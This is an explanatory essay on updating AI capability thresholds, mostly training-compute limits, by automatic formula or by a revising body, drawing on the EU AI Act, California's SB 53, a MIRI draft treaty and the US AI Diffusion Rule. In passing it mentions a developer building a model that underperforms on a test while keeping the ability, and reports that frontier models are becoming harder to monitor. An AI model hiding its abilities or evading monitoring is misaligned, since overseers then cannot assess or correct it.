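# Updating AI capability thresholds: by automatic formula or by decision of a body

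## What AI thresholds measure and why their numbers go out of date

A capability threshold is a number in a law or treaty above which an AI model, or the training run that produces it, falls under a duty or a ban. The number is usually an amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It can also be a score on a test of what the model can do. Governments have written such numbers into their rules since 2023, and the numbers go out of date quickly because each year it takes fewer operations to reach a given capability, while the largest developers use more of them. A legislature or a group of states can keep a threshold current by writing a formula that moves it automatically or by giving a body the power to revise it. Which works better depends a good deal on what the number was originally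 meant to represent.

Thresholds are ordinary legal devices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under closer scrutiny. American law, for example, treats banks as systemically important once their assets reach $250 billion. AI thresholds have an extra difficulty because the quantity they measure can become a poor indicator of the danger within a year or two.

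The highest of the main thresholds in force or proposed is about 100 times the lowest. The lowest is in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to halt the development of superhuman AI. The highest is in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable models of their day).

| Instrument | Threshold | Status | What crossing it triggers |
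|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | Public transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents to the state |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Proposal | Ban on the training run |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, though its provider can try to show otherwise. The number dates from 2023. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or defer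 the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used 10^26 FLOP, as the threshold for reporting to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order.

### Why the unit is compute

A regulator who wants to act before a model exists needs a quantity that somebody can know before the model exists. Training compute is one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the usual estimate for a language model:

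C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) active at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Both N and D are in the developer's plan before training starts. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final run begins that the run will cross the threshold.

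Compute has other advantages for a regulator. A cloud company can see how much hardware a customer uses without seeing the customer's model design or data, so outsiders have some way to check a declared figure. Training costs also rise with compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at roughly $7 million and of a 10^26 FLOP run at $70 million, assuming rather optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Most startups and university groups would fall below a threshold in that range.

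Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but nobody can yet forecast it reliably. Training loss, a measure of the model's errors on its training task, falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. They may be right that the underlying learning is gradual, but it often matters whether the answer is correct, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks similarly needs to know whether a model can produce one that works. Erben and colleagues find that compute partly predicts performance averaged over many tasks but is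 a poor guide to performance on any single task.

Testers can score a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Even then, as Heim and Koessler point out, testers have trouble proving that a model lacks an ability, and a developer could build a model that does badly on the chosen test but keeps the ability. Waiting for a score would defeat the purpose of a ban on training, because the dangerous model would already exist.

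Compute is only loosely connected to danger, because it correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and none of these correlations is tight. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine, and then use evaluations to decide which safety measures a developer must take. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)*, a proposal for an international pause on frontier training, instead uses compute to trigger the pause, arguing that evaluations can miss unknown risks, and uses evaluations to calibrate the threshold over time. The disagreement matters for updating because if the threshold for a pause is badly set, there may be no other provision to catch what it misses. A badly set filter leads to needless paperwork for some developers or a missed notification, and other provisions may catch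 the omission (the Commission can designate a European model that falls below the threshold).

A threshold's metric can go out of date as well as its number. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because fine-tuning a model afterwards usually took about 1% as much compute. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used around 20% of its R1 model's compute budget for post-training. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy gone wrong, since reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering have both grown in relative importance. Bommasani and colleagues sensibly conclude that a law should allow for changes to the metric as well as the number.

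### Two forces on the number

Suppose the unit holds up. The number still goes out of date, and for two reasons that call for opposite corrections.

One is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It rises as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. *The Closing Window (2026)* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the bottom of that range, if a threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP for two years, a model trained just below it can have capabilities that would have required about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A law meant to control a particular capability therefore has to lower its threshold. But *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous training could eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, or at the extreme on a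 single consumer graphics chip, which would make a compute threshold practically unenforceable at any level.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency has tripled since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP today amounts to 3 × 10^25 in base-year terms. A threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability therefore stays constant in effective compute and falls in plain FLOP as efficiency improves.

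The other force is spending. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, by the figures in Erben and colleagues, lately mostly because of purchases of more chips. Heim and Koessler also cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning hardware. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. In July 2024, one model available in the EU had an officially reported figure above 10^25 FLOP, outside estimates put a few others above it, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. By April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass that threshold within months. This is a reason to raise the number, since a regulator with limited staff cannot examine all of them closely, and many will be well behind the leading models.

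Erben and colleagues report that the industry has tended to put the savings from better algorithms into larger models rather than spend less, and that the forces have therefore tended not to cancel out.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, models beyond the frontier between 10^26 and 10^27, and models behind it between 10^24 and 10^25. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, these ranges had risen sixteenfold by 2026. A 10^26 threshold was at the upper edge of the frontier in 2024 and caught no officially reported model. On that growth assumption, it now falls in the range for models behind the frontier.

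Heim and Koessler see a dilemma even in efficiency gains alone. Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves keeps it matched to a given capability. But efficiency gains also put that capability within reach of less well-funded developers, so each cut brings startups and academics under duties designed for the richest companies and gives the regulator more developers to oversee. Raising the threshold spares them but leaves models with that capability without oversight. Cheaper hardware also creates pressure to raise the threshold, though it doesn't make any given training run less dangerous, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises the threshold for this reason accepts more risk.

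They argue, however, that efficiency gains set only the upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. The law aims to limit risk, and the risk from a given capability can shrink as defenders use AI and institutions learn to cope with attacks and failures. If efficiency triples in a year, but better defences mean that a model needs twice the effective compute to do the same harm, the threshold should fall by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. With enough adaptation, it could stay the same or rise. Regulators can also raise a threshold that was set as a precaution if they find that models above it are harmless.

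"Upper limit" is a little too strong, though. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that AI may help attackers more than defenders, and that malicious actors may become more numerous or more able. If either happens, the same capability becomes more dangerous, and the number has to fall faster than efficiency rises. The limit holds where society is adapting at least as fast as the threats are growing. Nobody has a good measure of that, so it would be hard to put in a formula.

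### Two purposes, two directions

Much of the apparent conflict over whether to raise or lower thresholds arises because people want them to serve different purposes. A threshold can keep a fixed level of capability under control, or it can pick out the few most advanced models at any time, so that officials see new capabilities when they first appear. MIRI's ban has the first purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* illustrates the second, describing the 10^26 FLOP threshold as intended to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems.

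Take a year in which the largest training run is 10^26 FLOP, and two countries that both set their threshold at 10^25. In the first country, 10^25 is what it currently takes to train a model with some capability that the legislature considers dangerous. The second country simply wants to watch every run at least a tenth as large as the biggest. Over the next twelve months algorithmic efficiency triples and the largest run grows fourfold. The first country's number should now be 10^25 / 3, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The second country's should be a tenth of 4 × 10^26, or 4 × 10^25. Both have responded correctly to the same year of progress, and their thresholds are twelve times apart. After a second such year the figures are 1.1 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^26, a gap of 144 times. (The twelve is no accident: it is the yearly growth in effective compute of the largest run, 3 × 4.)

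Somebody has to settle a threshold's purpose before a formula for it can be written. The first country needs T = T₀ / E, where T₀ is the original threshold and E is the efficiency gain since the base year. The second needs T = f × M, where M is the largest run to date and f is the chosen fraction. If they swapped formulas, the first country would exempt the models it was afraid of, and the second country's regulator would have to deal with many models far behind the leaders.

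The EU AI Act does not fully settle whether its threshold should follow the frontier or track a fixed level of capability. It defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, which implies that the number should follow the frontier. But the clause on amending the threshold lists "algorithmic improvements" among the developments to take into account, and these reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, which supports a lower number. Erben and colleagues list the choice of goal as an open question for the authorities. They prefer to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising the number to 10^26 FLOP. Independent experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice also asked for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk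 priorities for EU's code* (2025).

### Ways of changing the number

Automatic indexing changes a threshold by a formula fixed in advance, without a new decision. The formula's input is an index, a measured quantity such as algorithmic efficiency, the largest training run or a benchmark score. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold one order of magnitude below the highest-compute model at any given time. This is a frontier-relative threshold, the second country's rule with f set at a tenth. A preset schedule is a formula that depends only on the date, such as one that divides the threshold by three every January. It needs no measurement once the law is in force, but it goes wrong if progress departs from the forecast it was based on.

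Under body-decided revision, each change requires a new decision. In domestic law, a regulator, the public authority that applies the rules, may decide. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A law or treaty can also set up a technical body, a standing group of experts or officials that can propose or make technical changes. Under a treaty, the decision may instead belong to the conference of the parties, the meeting of all the states the treaty binds. Governments then answer for the result, and agreement can take longer.

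A treaty might combine the methods by using a formula and letting a technical body suspend or replace its result in stated circumstances. Heim and Koessler would let regulators update even a threshold that adjusts automatically, because a rule tied to the largest training run doesn't reflect what people have since learned about which models are dangerous.

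## The case for moving thresholds by formula

Supporters of automatic indexing argue that a formula keeps updating a threshold even when people fail to agree. If the threshold changes only when a body votes, a deadlock leaves the old number in place, and that number fits the technology a little worse every month. With a formula, opponents can't stop the next change just by blocking a vote, because they have to win one.

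The difference between updating by formula and by decision is large in a treaty that needs unanimity. Suppose ten states must all approve each yearly update, and each state is 95% likely to approve. If they decide independently, an update passes about 60% of the time, and three updates in a row pass about 21% of the time. In practice governments don't decide independently, and a treaty that required only a two-thirds majority would have much better odds. But the state with the most reason to object is the one whose companies the next update would newly cover, and the treaty may achieve little without that state.

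Delay does harm even when everyone eventually agrees. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and a body takes eighteen months to prepare, negotiate and adopt an update, a threshold that was right at the start will be about five times too high when it is adopted (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2). Legislatures can take far longer. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a US regulator to approve frontier models before training and again before release, recounts the history of American drug law. Congress had favoured a drug-safety law for some time but did not pass one until 1938, the year after a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. That law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

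An agency with its own rule-making power can move faster than a legislature or a conference of the parties. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, broadened the restrictions in October 2023 and updated them again in December 2024. Delay is therefore a much weaker argument for a formula when the alternative is a single regulator.

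A formula also lets the parties bargain once, before anyone knows whom the later thresholds will hurt. A government that can't tell whether its companies will lead or trail in 2035 has some reason to pick a rule it could accept either way. This works less well for the near future, because everyone already knows which countries have the leading developers. The parties would probably fight over the starting threshold as bitterly as over any later vote, but they would have to do so only once.

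Finally, anyone can compute the result of a formula. If the rule is "divide by three every January", a developer, a rival government and a journalist will all get the same answer without having to trust a committee. As the designs below show, formulas that depend on a measured index have only part of this advantage.

### Rules against discretion

Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether policymakers should bind themselves in advance. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the classic case for doing so in their 1977 article *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once a town stands on the plain, the government's best option will be to protect it, so they build there and the government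 ends up paying for dams.

Kydland and Prescott called a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. In their argument, even an honest and competent policymaker, making a sensible decision each time given the situation, gets a worse outcome than if they had been unable to decide again.

The same thing could happen with a falling ceiling on training runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator announces the ceiling will drop next year. If developers believe it, they build smaller data centres, and society loses benefits worth 2. If they don't believe it, they build large ones. Enforcing the ceiling would then strand the investment, a loss of 8, while waiving it would add risk equivalent to a loss of 5, so the regulator waives it. Because developers expect the waiver, they build the large data centres,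 and society loses 5 instead of the 2 it would have lost if nobody could waive the ceiling.

This reasoning applies much more to bans and expensive duties than to reporting. Filing a report costs too little to change what anyone builds, so a regulator has little reason to go back on the requirement later.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure. They also wanted changes to be slow and difficult except in emergencies, for instance by making new rules take effect only after two years. On that view, writing a formula into a treaty achieves little if a simple majority can amend it at the next meeting. But a binding formula also repeats its own errors, so it is better only if those errors would do less harm than policymakers giving in to the temptation to back down.

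### Why legislatures give up the decision

Politicians can claim credit for a pension increase they vote for, yet legislatures sometimes give up this discretion and make increases automatic. In *Automatic Government* (1988), a study of indexing in US federal policy, the American political scientist Kent Weaver argues that they do so largely because politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, and indexing spares them a recurring and politically dangerous vote.

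In 1972 Congress tied Social Security pensions to consumer prices, with automatic increases starting in 1975. Some fiscal conservatives supported this because Congress had been voting increases larger than inflation, and they expected a formula to cost less than the increases politicians would promise before each election. In 1981 Congress also indexed income-tax brackets, so that from 1985 inflation no longer pushed people into higher brackets without a vote to raise taxes.

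A yearly vote to lower an AI threshold will also draw loud complaints from the companies it newly catches, while the people it protects will hardly notice. For that reason, a legislator might well prefer a formula even without a view on time-inconsistency.

The American record also shows how indexing can fail. The 1972 pension formula overcompensated new retirees for inflation, and Congress had to correct it in 1977. Members of Congress also have a formula for their own pay, but they voted to block the automatic raise every year from 2010 to 2024 because accepting it would have drawn more blame than blocking it. Lawmakers could likewise block the formula for an AI threshold if it came to cover a popular product or many universities.

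### Early proposals for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought the idea of a falling compute threshold to a wide audience in March 2023, when he called in *TIME* for an end to large training runs. He wanted a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and he wanted governments to lower it over the years to compensate for better training algorithms. He gave no formula, starting number or rate, and did not say which body would lower the ceiling. Either an automatic index or a technical body could carry out his proposal.

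In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a lower one of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both were meant to apply until officials defined better technical conditions. A developer with better algorithms could stay below them by training an equally capable model with less compute.

One suggested repair was to adjust the reporting threshold for efficiency. Regulators would estimate how much compute a developer using standard methods needs to reach a worrying level of capability. A developer would then have to report if it used that much compute, or if it used less but reached the same capabilities with superior methods. In symbols, a developer reports when

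C × e ≥ T₀

where C is its training compute, e is the efficiency of its methods relative to the standard ones, and T₀ is the original threshold. With T₀ at 10^26, a company whose methods are four times as efficient as the standard would have to report a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, since that amounts to 1.2 × 10^26 in standard terms. A less skilled competitor could do the same run without reporting.

This is fairer than a single falling threshold, which treats every developer as if it had the best methods in the field. But it requires regulators to know e for each developer, whose methods are usually secret. They would also have to agree on the standard methods, predict how much compute each capability level needs, and redo both as advanced methods become standard.

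A critic can argue that a simple number is enough for a reporting duty, because complicated rules are harder to enforce and a reporting threshold only needs to cover the most powerful models at any given time.

The critic is right that adjusting for efficiency is the wrong correction for that purpose, but a fixed number won't serve it for long either, because the largest training runs keep growing. A formula that keeps up with them can be as simple as "a tenth of the largest run". How much this matters depends on how much work a report takes. If a developer can complete one in a few days, the government can go several years without a formula, even though the threshold will catch too many models.

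A badly chosen threshold does more harm when developers need permission to cross it. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring certification for every model above a large compute threshold, starting with authorisation to train. It lists five main obstacles to the scheme, one of which is that the threshold may not adequately filter out safe models. It recommends research into better filters, which it ranks as less urgent than work on evaluations but says should be finished by the time approval begins.

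### Five designs

Drafters can choose from at least five formulas, which differ in what someone has to measure and which way the threshold usually moves.

| Design | Formula for the threshold T | What somebody has to measure | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule | T = T₀ / d^t | Nothing after adoption | Whichever the drafters chose |
| Efficiency index | T = T₀ / g^t | g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Down |
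| Frontier-relative threshold | T = M / 10^k | M, the largest training run to date | Up |
| Benchmark index | T = c × B | B, the least compute that reaches a fixed score | Down |
| Open-weight index | T = T₀ or W, whichever is higher | W, the compute needed to match the best freely downloadable model | Up from T₀ |

Here t is the number of years since adoption, and d, k and c are constants that the drafters pick.

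A preset schedule, which divides the threshold by d each year, is the easiest to run. With a starting threshold T₀ of 10^25 FLOP and d = 2, the threshold falls to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, whatever happens in AI research. If d is less than 1, the threshold rises.

The US government published a real schedule of this kind in January 2025, although it limited chips instead of training runs. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued by BIS, controlled exports of AI chips and of the most advanced models. It let approved data-centre companies from outside a group of close US allies install up to a set amount of computing power in each country. BIS measured this in total processing performance, a rating of how much computation a chip can do. The schedule raised the allowance eightfold in steps, from 633 million units in the first quarter of 2025 (roughly 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) to 5,064 million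 in 2027 (roughly 320,000).

To get these figures, BIS estimated how large a cluster the biggest training runs would need over the next three years and set the allowances about twelve months, or one generation, behind. BIS therefore aimed to keep the allowances a fixed distance behind the frontier, but it based the schedule on a forecast of the frontier rather than on later measurements. The schedule stopped at 2027 because, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, national security needs, geopolitics and the industry were changing too much to fix later years. BIS planned to set the allowances for those years by annual review. That seems a sensible use of a preset schedule, since it covered about as long a period as BIS trusted its forecast.

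The efficiency index is the closest to what Yudkowsky asked for. Start from 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and suppose efficiency triples each year:

T(3) = 10^24 / 3^3 = 10^24 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

If the treaty fixes g as a constant, however, this is really a preset schedule. It becomes an efficiency index when somebody measures the gain each year and the formula divides the starting threshold by the product of the measured gains. If efficiency rose by factors of 3, 2 and 5 in successive years, the threshold would fall from 10^24 to 10^24 / 30, or about 3.3 × 10^22. If the required compute halves every eight months, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year, which is close to a tripling. Other estimates of g are much higher, and because the formula compounds g, the choice of estimate greatly affects the threshold.

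The ceiling would quickly become very low. At the hardware prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $26,000, which a university group could afford. After ten years of being cut to a third each year, the ceiling would be 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single chip doing 10^14 operations a second would reach in about two days. Inspectors could not enforce a ceiling that low, so a falling ceiling on training can probably only slow progress unless states also restrict AI chip production.

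A frontier-relative threshold avoids the problem because it rises with the largest training run. Suppose the threshold is set k orders of magnitude below the largest run to date, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With k = 1, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a developer then trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and models between the old and new thresholds are no longer covered. With k = 2, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 and would cover many more developers than with k = 1. The regulator has to find out the size of one training run a year, which the company responsible may not want to disclose.

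This design suits reporting duties but fails as a ban. If nobody may train above a tenth of the largest run to date, nobody can set a new record, so the ceiling never moves, however efficient training becomes. Counting only runs from the past year would make this worse. Next year's largest run could be no larger than this year's ceiling, and next year's ceiling would be a tenth of that run. The limit would shrink at least tenfold every year, whether or not the danger had changed.

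With a benchmark index, the regulator asks how much compute it currently takes to reach a chosen score on a chosen test. Suppose the score marks a dangerous level of skill at cyberattacks, and the least compute any model is known to have used to reach it is 10^25 FLOP. A ban has to apply from a point below that, so the drafters set the multiplier c at one half, which makes the first threshold 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Two years later a developer reaches the same score with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the threshold falls to 4 × 10^23.

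A benchmark index is based directly on the ability that the law is about, so it doesn't need a general estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which may hide large differences between abilities. Since the score stays fixed, it doesn't matter if the best models later get every question right. The weakness is that the regulator learns about a more efficient method only after somebody has trained a model with it and disclosed the compute. By then a model with the dangerous ability exists, which its developer may have trained legally below the old threshold. The margin c is meant to absorb this lag, but a margin of one half would have been far too small in the example, where the required compute fell more than twelvefold.

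The fifth design ties the threshold to open-weight models, whose weights (the trained values of their parameters) are published for anyone to download. The rationale is that guarding a model achieves little if a stronger one is already available to everyone. This design doesn't exactly serve either of the two purposes described earlier, because the threshold follows what an adversary can get for free, which may be well behind the frontier but still dangerous.

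### The floating line in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS included an open-weight index in the AI Diffusion Rule alongside its chip schedule. The rule required a company to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one with unpublished weights, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more, counting both the initial run and later training such as fine-tuning. BIS would normally refuse a licence for export outside a group of allied countries.

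In the Federal Register, BIS explained that it set the starting threshold at 10^26 operations partly because controls on models trained with fewer would not work. Some of those models had shown worrying capabilities, but they were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts expected the next generation, at 10^26, to make threatening activities significantly easier. BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

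BIS left open-weight models uncontrolled. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models, and thought that for the time being their benefits outweighed their risks. But if somebody later published an open-weight model trained with well over 10^26 operations, American companies would need a licence to export closed models weaker than one foreigners could download.

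The rule dealt with this by exempting closed models below the level of the best published open-weight model. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the exemption as letting the threshold "float upwards" with published open-weight models. The release of a sufficiently powerful open-weight model would raise the threshold for every exporter at once, without any official having to act.

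Accounts differ on what the moving threshold tracked. ArentFox Schiff describes the threshold as the operations needed to train the most advanced published model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes it as the minimum operations needed to train an AI that performs as well as the most advanced open-weight model. These measures can differ if training is becoming more efficient. Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations, and better methods could now match it with 2 × 10^26. If the threshold follows the published model's own training run, it is 5 × 10^26, and a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 is exempt. If it follows the minimum, it is 2 × 10^26, and the same closed model needs a licence.

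The threshold can also fall again in the version with the minimum. If efficiency then triples and nobody publishes a stronger model, the minimum falls to about 6.7 × 10^25, below the floor, so the threshold returns to 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt in the first year and controlled in the second, although neither it nor the published model had changed. A drafter could prevent this by comparing each closed model with the minimum at the time of its training, or by comparing performance directly.

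The formula moved the threshold without a decision, but somebody still had to judge when two models perform equally well, so the result was not something everyone could compute. ArentFox Schiff notes that exporters could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, and could ask BIS for a ruling if unsure.

Law firms' summaries disagree even on the simpler arithmetic. The rule also exempted closed models built from open-weight ones, provided the extra training stayed below a limit. ArentFox Schiff and Perkins Coie both give the limit as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%, whichever is higher, but they differ on what the 25% is a share of. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) gives 10^25 operations or 10%. With the larger figures, the percentage sets the limit once the base exceeds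 10^26 operations, so this second limit would have risen too.

An open-weight index would have more effect now than it could have had in January 2025. WilmerHale reports that BIS then believed no existing model met the conditions for control, and no open-weight model was known to exceed 10^26, so the index could not have raised the threshold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open-weight models have since been getting closer to the most capable proprietary systems. As the gap narrows, the exemption covers more closed models, until only the newest few remain under control. An export-control agency may be content with that, but a safety regulator would be giving up oversight of dangerous models because other dangerous models were already outside it.

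BIS abandoned the rule before the threshold could move. It had issued the rule a week before President Biden left office, and most duties were due to start on 15 May 2025. That month, under the Trump administration, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

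A new administration dropped the whole rule, including the formula, without a vote in Congress. It was not reacting to a change in the threshold, which had never moved. Kydland and Prescott argued that rules should be hard to change, which is difficult to achieve with an agency regulation. A statute would have lasted longer, and a treaty perhaps longer still, although states can usually withdraw from treaties.

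## The case for leaving revision to a body

A formula in a treaty would be much harder to drop than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. Supporters of revision by a body see this as a danger, because the drafters' mistakes would last as long as the formula. Suppose a treaty starts with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and divides it each year by the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency, but the right starting ceiling was 10^23. Even with accurate measurements, the ceiling will stay ten times too high, because the formula adjusts only for changes since the base year. Correcting the starting ceiling would require a new decision.

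Drafters should expect mistakes of that size. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI proposal with the 10^24 ceiling, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call their own thresholds guesses that need further study. They write that they chose low numbers because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. If the ceiling proves too low or too high, somebody has to be able to change it, even in a year when efficiency hasn't changed.

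### What a single index misses

Risk depends on more than any one index measures, and the EU AI Act already allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should weigh, including the size of the model and of its training data, its benchmark scores, its autonomy and its reach. The Act presumes reach to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. An official can decide that a model with alarming scores and few users matters more than a mediocre one with many users. A formula would need fixed weights for scores and users, and nobody knows what those weights should be.

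A threshold can also be too low for some models and too high for others. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call this outcome unfortunate but entirely plausible in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. For example, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26 that has done no noticeable harm in two years of use, but miss a model trained with 10^25 that can help an amateur break into computer networks. The second model might need so little compute because its developer trained it to imitate a much larger model, a technique called distillation. No single threshold could exempt the first model and cover the second. A body could keep the threshold, exempt the older model and write a separate rule for distilled ones. Arnold and Bernardo suggest an exemption of this kind for models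 that have not contributed to a specified risk after months of use.

Some relevant evidence will be of a kind the drafters didn't anticipate. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, they may justify a lower threshold, but the change would not show up in algorithmic efficiency or the size of the largest training run.

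A body can use the same indices as a formula without having to obey them. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a Commission plan to combine forecasts from across the industry on compute capacity, algorithmic efficiency and the availability of data. If the forecasts disagree, officials can act on the part they trust, or wait. They can also publish a proposed change and listen to the people it would affect. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model may discover only from such a proposal that the new threshold would cover it. (Large companies will usually make themselves heard better than hospitals, and consultation gives them an opening for lobbying.)

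Arnold and Bernardo give three reasons for legislators to hesitate before handing over this power: companies may find the changes unpredictable, an agency may extend the law to things legislators never meant to regulate, and the agency may lack the staff or knowledge to do the job. They recommend guarding against overreach with a purpose clause, which could, for instance, confine future updates to models that are the most advanced in some domain or that substantially increase a named risk. They would address the lack of knowledge by naming a competent updater and giving it data, money and access to experts. Both remedies seem workable, but a purpose clause does nothing to make a body act, and inaction has been the bigger difficulty in Europe.

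### Why states may want a number they can reopen

States may be more willing to join a treaty if they can revisit its terms. Barbara Koremenos, an American political scientist, built a formal model of this in her 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. In the model, states expect an agreement to benefit them jointly, but they don't know how the gains will be divided. They can fix the terms permanently, or sign for a limited period, see how the agreement works and then renegotiate. Renegotiation is a burden, but it is worthwhile if the states are very unsure who will gain, if they strongly dislike the risk of losing, and if they learn something lasting about the division of gains during the first period.

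The option to renegotiate can determine whether states sign a treaty at all, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ten-year AI treaty will bring one of two states a gain of 5 a year and the other a loss of 3, and each state is equally likely to be the one that gains. On average, each gains 1 a year. But both governments count losses double, so each values the treaty at (5 − 6) / 2 = −0.5 a year, or −5 over ten years, and both refuse to sign. Now suppose they can renegotiate after two years and share the gains equally from then on, but renegotiating reduces the treaty's value to each state by 2. The first two years are worth −1 to each state and the remaining eight are worth 8. After subtracting 2 for the renegotiation, each state values the treaty at 5, so both sign.

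Koremenos's main historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. Several states without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, objected because they were unsure how it would affect their security and civil nuclear industries. The negotiators settled on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide on an extension. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. In a 2005 article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of international agreements and found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to limit an agreement's duration.

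In Koremenos's model, a government that can't tell whom a neutral formula will hurt may still refuse it if it mainly fears a bad outcome, even when the odds are fair. This counters the argument that governments will accept a neutral formula under such uncertainty.

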